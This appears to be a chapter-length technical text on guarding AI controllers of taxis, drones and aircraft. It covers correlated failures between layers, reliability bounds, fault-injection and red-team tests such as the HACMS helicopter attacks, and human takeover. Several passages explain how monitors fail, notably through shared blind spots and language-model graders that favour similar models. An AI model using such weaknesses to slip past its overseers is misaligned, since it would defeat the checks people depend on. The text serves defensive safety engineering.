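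Finally, the fallback may be safe only in the setting its proof covers. The braking proof includes an obstacle in front of the taxi but no traffic behind. Suppose a lorry is following 10 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The lorry needs 37.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the taxi unless the taxi moves forward at least 27.5 metres. But the taxi is only 25.7 metres from the obstacle when the guard acts, so no braking force avoids both collisions. A proof that included the lorry would show that the taxi had already left its safe envelope by then. The guard could prevent this by slowing the taxi gently whenever a vehicle follows too closely, but engineers would include that rule only if they had already considered following traffic.

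## How often separate layers fail together

Road conditions may not match the assumptions in a guard's proof, so engineers also want to know how often the guard and the AI controller will fail together. Engineers usually measure a protective layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. Suppose a taxi's AI controller chooses a dangerous path in one of every 10,000 difficult situations, and its guard would respond wrongly in one of every 10,000. If they fail independently, they fail together in one of every 100 million difficult situations. Engineers could then build a very safe taxi from two fairly ordinary parts and test each part separately.

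Two failures are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. Developing two layers with separate teams, in separate offices and in different programming languages does not guarantee independence, because both layers still have to handle the same roads.

### Some situations are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how far the simple multiplication can be wrong. They imagined all the programs that different programmers might write to one specification, and defined θ(*x*) as the share of those programs that fail on input *x*. If two programs are picked at random, both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging this over the inputs that occur in use gives

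P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so the first term is the joint failure probability if programs failed independently. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs, and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 99 percent of demands are easy, and a program has a 0.00001 chance of failing on each. The other 1 percent are hard, and the chance is 0.01. A single program then fails about 1.1 times in 10,000 demands. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together about once in 83 million demands. The formula gives about once in a million, some 80 times as often, and nearly all of these joint failures occur on hard demands. If one program has just failed, there is a 91 percent chance that the demand was hard, so the chance that the other fails on the same demand is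 almost 1 percent.

Adding more programs helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. If the failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17. If most programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding programs makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

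Different situations may be hard for layers with different designs. A covariance then replaces the variance. It measures how far the difficulties of the two layers rise and fall together, and it can be negative. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each have the failure rates in the example above, but no situation is hard for both. They fail together about twice in a billion demands, a sixth of the rate for independent layers. But if a tenth of the situations that are hard for one are also hard for the other, the joint rate rises to one in 10 million, eight times the rate for independent layers. A designer would have to know the overlap very accurately to rely on either figure.

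### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Leveson and John Knight, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students there and at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random inputs, which Leveson and Knight estimated to represent about 20 years of use. They compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been tested extensively.

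Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed, whereas only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

In the published counts, an average pair of programs failed together on 13 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been less than one. A majority vote among three programs would have failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for an average single program. That is a useful improvement of about 17 times, but with independent failures it would have been more than 600 times.

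Some of the shared faults came from the same misconception. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these mistakes.

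### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, an early advocate of running several versions of a program, and his former students. They argued that the programmers were students doing classwork, the problem was small, and the testing and the rules for keeping programmers apart were inadequate. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which identical faults were rare.

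*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the Los Angeles group counted identical faults but did not test whether failures were independent. Different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, for example when both occur in code that handles the same unusual case. Knight and Leveson add that the Los Angeles specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than their own specification did. The Los Angeles programmers were also students.

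The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group, which tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The group used a development method close to the one in Los Angeles and included John Kelly, one of the critics. Voting among three of its programs cut the failure rate by a factor of about 30, so redundancy was again valuable, but multiplying the programs' failure rates was still unjustified.

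Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would probably not have reduced shared failures much. All these programs were small, and the original experiment covered only one problem, so its factor of ten does not carry over to other systems such as a taxi's guard, which could do better or worse. The experiments show that engineers need evidence that layers fail independently before they multiply failure rates, and that separate development is not enough evidence.

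### A guard simple enough to be perfect

In some cases, engineers can still multiply two probabilities. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. It has a primary system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary system that does not depend on software. Either can shut down the reactor. Regulators required the primary system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was so simple that its designers might plausibly have claimed it had no design faults.

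Littlewood and Rushby call such a layer "possibly perfect". A perfect layer never fails in a way that violates the critical safety requirements, however long it runs. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the main channel fails on a random demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

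1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system does not fail.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time the main channel does.
3. The system therefore fails only if the main channel fails on this demand and the simple channel is imperfect. The chance of this is at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

The multiplication is valid because imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel. A hard demand makes the main channel more likely to fail, but it does not change whether the simple channel has a flaw. With two ordinary channels, a hard demand makes both more likely to fail.

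In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and the same doubt can affect both estimates. If the main channel fails in testing, assessors may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for causes that could defeat both channels, so the chance of failure is at most about

*C* + *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>

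where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the assessors' estimates. They suggest values of 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *P*<sub>A</sub> and 1 in 100 for *P*<sub>B</sub>. The total is 2 in 100,000, and half of it is common-cause failure. If better engineering reduced *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but *C* would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. UK nuclear guidance recommends not claiming a lower figure than that for common-cause failure.

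Another method avoids a separate term for common causes. If assessors are 95 percent confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent confident of the same for *p*<sub>B</sub>, they can be at least 85 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Littlewood and Rushby summarise this rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The remaining 15 percent of doubt is large, and the rule doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be if the claim is wrong.

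Connections between layers can make them fail together. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on a flight to London because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in others. Both computers that moved fuel between tanks had faults, and the one the system selected as healthier could not send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed completely. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this rule to prevent false alarms, but it made the backup warning depend on the system it was supposed to check.

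For a guard that watches a continuously running controller, the bound becomes a rate. Suppose a taxi's AI controller takes a dangerous action once in 10,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its guard is imperfect. Multiplying the two gives one undetected dangerous action in 10 million hours. But if the taxi and its guard share a perception system that misses a pedestrian in the taxi's path once in a million hours, the total rises to about 11 in 10 million hours. The shared failure accounts for 10 of those 11, so further improvements to the guard's code make almost no difference.

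The guard's rules also have to correspond to the danger. Littlewood and Rushby accept that software can check a condition perfectly, but not that the condition can be a perfect sign of danger, because sensors are fallible and the sign works better in some situations than in others. Engineers therefore have to estimate how reliable the sign is. A drone's geofence comes close to what the bound needs, since engineers can assess the positioning system separately. A taxi guard that relies on learned perception to find pedestrians does not qualify as a possibly perfect layer because, although its code may be perfect, its failures still depend on how hard each scene is to interpret.

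### False alarms need their own calculation

A second layer that can stop a machine reduces the number of missed dangers, but it can also stop the machine unnecessarily. The chance of a missed danger depends on how often danger arises. False alarms can happen at any time, and the AI controller cannot prevent them, because the second layer runs many times a second even when nothing is wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore give the guard a separate probability of imperfection for false alarms. They multiply this probability by the rate at which an imperfect guard would raise false alarms, then add the rate of false alarms from shared parts such as sensors. To compare the two kinds of failure, they multiply each rate by the harm of its worst consequence. A guard that detects danger very well can still make the system worse if its false alarms are frequent or harmful enough.

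On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as evidence that one of the aircraft's data buses had failed. But the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor followed its rule correctly and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays for a while as they tried to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution, because no sign of the fault would have been reliable enough for it to use.

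When a false alarm does serious harm, they suggest that the chance of an imperfect guard may have to be as low as one in a million. This limit can be looser if testing shows that even an imperfect guard would rarely raise a false alarm. For a taxi, an unnecessary lane change does little harm but an emergency stop in front of a lorry could kill someone, so the two responses need different limits.

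### What testing can and cannot establish

To be 95 percent confident that a system fails at most once in *N* demands, engineers need to test it on about 3*N* random demands without a failure. That means 30,000 tests for a failure rate of one in 10,000, and 300 million for one in 100 million, which would take about 570 years at one test a minute. Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. The test demands must also occur in the same proportions as in real use, and the engineers need a reliable way to tell whether each response was correct.

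It takes 60,000 tests in total to show that each of two layers fails at most once in 10,000 demands, but separate tests reveal little about how often both fail together. To show that this happens at most once in 100 million demands, engineers would need to test the layers together 300 million times, as many as if the whole system were a single part. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at these levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption that the layers fail independently, and that the other arguments for it are not strong enough to take it for granted.

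Prior confidence can reduce the number of tests. Suppose assessors have good reasons to believe, with probability *c*, that a guard is perfect. If it is not, it fails with some unknown probability *q* on each demand. After *n* demands without a failure, the chance that it fails on the next one is

(1 − *c*)*q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

Conservative Bayesian inference uses the value of *q* that makes this chance largest, so the assessors do not have to guess it. The worst value is close to 1/*n*, because a much less reliable guard would probably have failed in the tests already, and a much more reliable one would be unlikely to fail next time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most about 0.37(1 − *c*)/(*cn*). After 10,000 successful tests, this limit is about 4 in a million with 90 percent confidence in perfection and about 37 in a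 million with 50 percent confidence.

If *c* is zero, the method gives no useful limit. An assessor who was certain of some failure rate before testing would still believe it after any number of successful tests, so testing supports a prediction only when combined with some prior belief. For the same reason, Bloomfield and Rushby's year-by-year predictions for aircraft start from confidence in the design.

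The same reasoning applies to whole systems. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* derives a cautious starting estimate for two diverse channels and updates it after demands without failure. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that it makes no practical difference. Quasi-perfection is easier to defend, though an assessor's doubts about the two channels can still be related.

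Assessors can justify more prior confidence in a simple guard than in an AI controller. A short program with a checked proof gives them a reason to assign a substantial *c*. Nobody has a comparable reason to believe that a large perception network will never miss a pedestrian, and the first serious miss would reduce *c* to zero. A failure in a guard's final tests would also reduce its *c* to zero, and Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel rather than correct the fault and keep the original claim.

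### Learned components with the same blind spots

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made it much cheaper and that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. Extra versions are useful only if they fail on different inputs. Learned components may fail on the same ones because they are often trained on the same data, by similar methods, and toward the same objective.

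A small shared blind spot is enough to cancel most of the benefit of adding layers. Suppose seven detectors each miss 5 percent of pedestrians overall, but 1 percent of pedestrians are so hard to see that each detector misses them 90 percent of the time. Then about one pedestrian in 200 gets past all seven detectors, compared with fewer than one in a billion if their misses were independent.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measured how often image-recognition networks and people got the same images wrong, after allowing for the overlap that their accuracy would produce by chance. Convolutional networks made remarkably similar errors whatever their architecture, while the overlap between networks and people was only slightly above chance. This suggests that changing a network's architecture adds less diversity than using a different kind of judge, although a person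 cannot check every frame from a taxi's cameras.

Different language models also often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A system that raises an alarm when two models disagree would miss these shared errors. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

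*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When models graded others' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves. A guard built from a model similar to the controller could therefore be too lenient exactly when the controller is wrong. These studies used text questions, so their figures do not apply to pedestrian detection, but they are evidence against assuming that better models will make more independent guards.

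Layers are most likely to fail together when a model is guarded by a copy of itself, an arrangement McDermid and colleagues at York warn against. If the copy receives the same input and does the same task, it makes the same mistake, so the two together fail no less often than one model alone. On the Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996, the backup computer failed for the same reason as the main one because both ran the same software. Giving the copy a different task may help, since checking a plan can be easier than making it, but engineers would have to measure the benefit.

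Improving two layers can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for ordinary programs, which debugging makes more reliable but possibly less diverse. The same might happen if developers retrain a taxi's controller and guard on the same recorded mistakes. Each would miss fewer pedestrians, but a larger share of the remaining misses might be common to both.

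### When a standard allows two parts to share the burden

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, lets engineers split a demanding requirement between two parts. It assigns safety requirements an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, and uses the label QM for parts that need only ordinary quality management. Engineers can meet a level D requirement with two parts at level B, with one at C and one at A, or with one at D and one at QM.

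The standard mainly requires that each part can satisfy the original safety requirement by itself and that the two parts are sufficiently independent. To show independence, engineers analyse whether a fault in one part could make the other fail, and whether a single cause, such as a shared power supply, sensor or design mistake, could make both fail. They must control any plausible cause they find. Running the same software twice is generally not enough, because both copies contain the same design faults.

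For a taxi, the natural split is to put the guard at D and the AI controller at QM. When engineers divide a requirement between a function and the safety mechanism that protects it, the standard recommends giving the mechanism the higher level. But the guard must then keep the taxi safe from the hazard without help from the controller. If both use the same local model, they are not independent and the split is not justified. The split would be easier to justify if the guard had its own radar, provided that fog, spray or a badly aligned bumper would not impair both that radar and the controller's sensor.

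Aviation guidelines have a similar rule. According to Littlewood and Rushby, they allow a main channel developed to the moderate level C to form a system of the highest level, A, if its monitor meets level A. Littlewood and Rushby's bound gives such combinations a mathematical basis when the monitor is possibly perfect. ISO 26262's option of two level B parts has no equivalent basis if both parts are complex, because the joint failure rate then depends on a covariance that engineers can rarely measure. The standard requires engineers to look for common causes of failure, but the 27 programs failed together on the inputs that programmers found hard, even though they had separate authors and shared no code.

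## Tests of guards and isolation on working systems

An AI controller and its guard should rarely fail together, so engineers seldom wait for that to happen. They use fault injection, which means making the controller fail on purpose and observing what the guard does. They may replace the controller's commands, disturb the machine or let an attacker into the software. Such a test can show how well a protective layer copes with a particular fault, but not how often that fault would occur in use.

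### A pendulum, a rover and a cardboard box

Nesti and colleagues tested the Simplex architecture on two machines controlled by small neural networks. One was a laboratory pendulum that a motor must keep upright. The guard calculated an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the calculated safe envelope. When the index reached 1, the guard switched to the fallback controller. It returned control to the network only when the index was below 0.1, so that the two controllers would not alternate rapidly.

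The researchers then gave the pendulum a hard push. The network drove it towards instability, so the guard switched control to the fallback, which restored the balance before the network took over again. In simulations that varied the pendulum's properties by 5 percent, the researchers also found no state in the envelope from which the fallback failed.

The theory requires the guard to predict where each command will take the pendulum. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because the computer had too little time, so their guard checked only the current state. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The omission never caused a failure in their experiments, but a bad enough command could in principle put the pendulum beyond recovery before the guard reacted.

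The other machine was a small rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its guard used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to check for obstacles straight ahead and 45 degrees to each side. As an obstacle got closer, the guard limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. If the obstacle came closer still, the guard stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

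Nesti and colleagues tested this guard in three ways. They drove the rover toward a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the guard issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. Finally, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover weaved more than usual and the guard slowed it several times, but it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

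These were sample runs, with no collision rates or comparison with an unguarded rover, so they do not show how many collisions the guard prevented. The imitation attack tested the speed limits but not the partition, because the researchers changed the commands through a channel they had built for the purpose and did not try to break out of the network's virtual machine.

Nesti and colleagues also gave the guard smaller margins at the sides than in front, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger side margins would have caused many needless stops.

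### Missed obstacles and needless stops

Bansal and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated car with a learned driving model. They recorded the model's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with a stationary obstacle ahead, so the car behaved as if its perception had missed the obstacle.

The tests compared the learned model alone with the same model under each of two guards, both of which detected obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm. The older guard could not tell which lane an obstacle was in, so it also braked for obstacles beside the car's path. The newer, cooperative guard also used the learned model's lane detection. It braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, released the throttle without braking for those in the next lane, and ignored those further away. Each of the three setups had ten runs with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten with one close beside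 it.

| | Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Older guard | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooperative guard | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A run ended whenever the car came to a full stop. The unguarded model passed the obstacle beside the lane every time, so stopping for it was unnecessary. The older guard stopped the car in nine of ten runs and the cooperative guard in three. According to Bansal and colleagues, the cooperative guard braked only when the obstacle appeared to stick out slightly into the car's lane. Completed runs took about 15 seconds with a guard, compared with 10.5 without one.

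Neither guard allowed a collision, but ten runs are too few to show that they are equally safe. Ten runs without a collision rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only collision rates above about 26 percent. The cooperative guard has an additional weakness, because wrong lane detection could make it ignore an obstacle straight ahead. The experiment could not reveal this because Bansal and colleagues assumed that lane detection was always correct.

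They did derive the added risk mathematically. Suppose that the learned model misses an obstacle and also gets the lane wrong. The chance of a dangerous action is then:

- *f*₁ with the older guard
- *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂*f*₃ with the cooperative guard
- *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂ with no guard

*f*₁ is the chance that the lane error causes a dangerous action by itself, for example by making the car drift out of its lane. *f*₂ is the chance that the missed obstacle causes one if no guard intervenes, and *f*₃ is the chance that the lane error misleads the guard. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the results are 20, 56 and 92 percent. In this situation, the cooperative guard would provide half the benefit of the older one.

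Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, which is reasonable if the two errors rarely occur together. To choose between the guards, engineers would need to know how often the errors coincide and how dangerous needless stops are. The simulated road had no other traffic, so a sudden stop could not cause a rear-end collision.

A guard can also reduce needless stops by sending the planner information about the obstacle. The learned model in this experiment could not accept such information, so Bansal and colleagues tested this in another simulator with a different planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs in which its perception had missed an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner started to change lanes before the car was close enough for the guard to brake, so the number of needless stops depends on the planner as well as the guard.

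### Attackers inside a helicopter

Professional attackers tested partitions much harder in the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. The targets were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* reports that the attackers had little difficulty with the original quadcopter and compromised the original helicopter within an hour. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

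Engineers then rebuilt much of the software. The helicopter has a flight computer that flies it and a mission computer that communicates with the ground and runs equipment such as a camera. The engineers divided the mission computer into partitions on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code. Researchers have proved that this code meets its specification and that one partition can affect another only through channels the designers allowed. The camera software still ran on ordinary Linux, inside its own partition. The engineers expected it to have security flaws and relied on the partition to contain them.

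DARPA's *HACMS* describes how the attackers, who had access to the source code and design documents, spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The organisers then gave them full control of the camera partition, but they could not break out of it. In February 2017 they attacked again while the helicopter was flying in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. One attack came from a USB device and another from the camera software, which tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. Both failed, and the pilot did not touch the controls.

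Professional attackers targeted the same kind of vehicle before and after the changes, which makes this a much stronger comparison than the rover tests. However, the engineers had also rewritten critical software in a safer programming language and added checks on who could give commands, so keeping attackers out cannot be credited to the partitions alone. The camera test is better evidence for the partitions, because the attackers started inside one.

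The programme was designed to stop intruders from taking over the aircraft. It was not meant to block harmful commands from authorised users, because Cofer and colleagues assumed that a military operator might have reasons to give any command, even one that would crash the aircraft. A compromised camera could also send false information through its permitted channel. The mission software checked this information, but plausible errors could pass.

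In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) try to close part of this gap. They address harmful commands that have the right format and come from an authorised source, such as one that opens a drone's parachute at the wrong moment. They combine seL4 partitions with a monitor that checks whether each command is appropriate in the circumstances. The monitor can stop harmful commands that a partition would let through, and the partitions prevent compromised software from bypassing the monitor. They built this system for simulated drones running widely used flight software.

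A language model directing a drone could cause the same problem without an attacker, because its foolish commands would also be authorised. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a Simplex layer for such machines. The language model would help with perception and planning but not control the machine directly.

This research agenda explains why such guards might work but does not measure how well they do. A useful test would report both the share of harmful instructions the robot carries out and the share of harmless tasks it fails to complete because of the guard. It would need both because a guard that blocked every instruction would prevent all harmful actions but make the robot useless.

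### Learned controllers in a fighter jet

The US Air Force and DARPA have let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* says the 21 flights came before the dogfights, so the total number of flights may have been higher.

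The learned controllers flew inside a conventional protective layer that dates from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the layer monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that just after a trip things still appear to be going wrong, then slowly improve. He called this disconcerting but said that the trips protected the aircraft very well.

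An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this layer let developers update a learned controller with flight data and fly it again within hours. This supports the argument that guards make controllers easier to replace.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but Kohler does not report how often the automatic trips disconnected it. The lack of pilot interventions could be evidence that the controller flew safely without approaching a limit, or that the protective layer worked by repeatedly disconnecting it.

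The tests also left out much of the difficulty of perception. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The AI therefore did not have to detect an opponent hidden by cloud or glare. This may change, since The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the aircraft is due to receive a radar. Test pilots are still on board to disengage the AI if necessary.

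### A pilot who tries to break the limits

A safety trip takes control away from the experimental controller completely. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler guard on the same aircraft. It is based on control barrier functions but does not look for the closest safe command. Instead, it mixes the pilot's command with the command for a backup manoeuvre:

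command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Well inside the safe envelope, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. As the aircraft approaches the edge, λ rises towards 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over. For this aircraft, the backup was a level 180-degree turn. The guard finds the distance to the edge by repeatedly predicting whether the aircraft could still complete that turn without breaking a limit.

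A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits over five flights. The guard had to keep the aircraft on one side of a geofence, between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and between 0.2 and 4 g, in various combinations. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. In one, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft towards the geofence, but the guard kept it flying parallel to the boundary.

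The aircraft still exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The guard's equations simplified how the aircraft responds to commands, so the aircraft overshot even though the commands were within the limit. Singletary and colleagues suggest a larger margin or a more detailed model. Even overshoots this small mean that the limit needs a margin before anyone treats it as absolute.

The same trade-off as in the car experiment appeared in a different form. The guard began restricting the pilot relatively far from the minimum altitude, sooner than necessary. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A guard that took control more firmly would reduce the bobbing, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limit.

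A hostile pilot is a good test of whether a guard can stop a controller that heads straight for a known limit, but a neural network might fail in stranger ways, such as by changing its commands much faster than a person could. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a neural controller under a related guard, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Singletary also runs a company that develops such guards, which is a reason for other teams to repeat the flight tests.

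### Faults that the experimenter did not choose

To predict how often a guarded controller will do something dangerous in service, engineers would need to add up its possible faults:

rate of unstopped dangerous actions = *r*₁*m*₁ + *r*₂*m*₂ + *r*₃*m*₃ + …

For each kind of fault, *r* is how often it would lead to a dangerous action without a guard, and *m* is the chance that the guard fails to stop that action. Fault injection can estimate *m* for the faults the experimenter chose, but it can't estimate *r* and gives no information about kinds of fault the experimenter left out.

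Suppose a taxi's guard stops every dangerous action in tests that inject faults. How much it reduces dangerous actions in service depends on what share of them such faults would cause, which the tests don't measure. If the share is 90 percent, the guard reduces dangerous actions at least tenfold, but if it is only half, the guard might only halve them.

Even a realistic fault can be too simple a test of a guard. In the car experiment, the learned model never detected the obstacle. A real perception system might detect a pedestrian, lose them for a second and then place them in the wrong lane. A guard that brakes reliably for an obstacle the model never detects could respond badly to one that keeps appearing and disappearing.

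A more serious problem is that fault injection usually breaks the controller and leaves the guard working. The rover's lidar could detect the cardboard box, and Bansal and colleagues assumed that all the car's sensors worked. Such tests cannot measure how often glare, rain or a damaged sensor would disable the controller and the guard together. Engineers could inject these common causes too, but only the ones they anticipate.

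Independent attackers reduce this bias because they look for faults that the designers overlooked. But they have limited time and work within agreed rules, which in HACMS excluded radio jamming. Their failure to break in is evidence about the attacks they tried, but it is little evidence about accidents that involve no attacker.

Tests on real machines can also expose hazards that nobody planned to test for. During some of the X-62A flights, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while the guard was enforcing limits on altitude, position and g-force. The guard did not limit speed, and its equations did not describe how speed changed, so a simulation based on the same equations would not have shown the problem. To address it, Singletary and colleagues suggest that the guard also limit the aircraft's pitch and the angle at which its wings meet the air.

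## Experiments on human monitoring and takeover

A person is often the last protective layer when a guard fails to detect a hazard, as the X-62A's guard failed to detect the loss of speed. "Human override" can mean at least four different jobs, and someone who could do one well may be unable to do another.

### Four kinds of override

A monitor, such as the safety driver in a test car, watches the machine continuously and has to notice problems without being alerted. A driver or pilot on standby can attend to something else until the machine signals for a takeover. A remote adviser answers queries sent by a vehicle that keeps driving itself. A person with a stop button, such as a factory worker beside a robot, can end the operation but cannot steer it.

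| Role | Time to act | Information needed | Practice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitor | Seconds, without warning | The surroundings, what the machine is doing and what it should be doing | Spotting rare faults, and controlling the machine by hand |
| Driver or pilot on standby | Seconds to a minute after a request | Why the machine needs help, and what is nearby | Manual control and takeovers |
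| Remote adviser | Seconds to minutes, if the vehicle can wait safely | Live video, the vehicle's question and the local traffic rules | Unusual scenes, and several requests at once |
| Holder of a stop button | Until the danger becomes harm | Whether there is a danger, and whether stopping is safe | Little, beyond learning when not to stop |

A stop button works only where stopping is safe, even though pressing it seems the easiest of these jobs. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which stopped driverless cars caused problems. Firefighters and other first responders had to contact remote staff or disable the cars by hand, which took time they needed for the emergency.

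### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the first two jobs are so hard. Designers automate a process partly because they regard its operators as unreliable. They then leave those operators the tasks they could not automate, including handling whatever goes wrong.

Automation also deprives operators of the practice that these tasks require. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has long been watching the automation may perform like a beginner. Takeovers tend to happen when the process is behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

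Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that in manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no such preparation. Operators cannot solve this by watching constantly, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, operators also have no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

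Bainbridge's advice depended on how fast a failure develops. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. When failures develop at intermediate speeds, operators can gain time with a few actions they have often rehearsed on a realistic simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at work.

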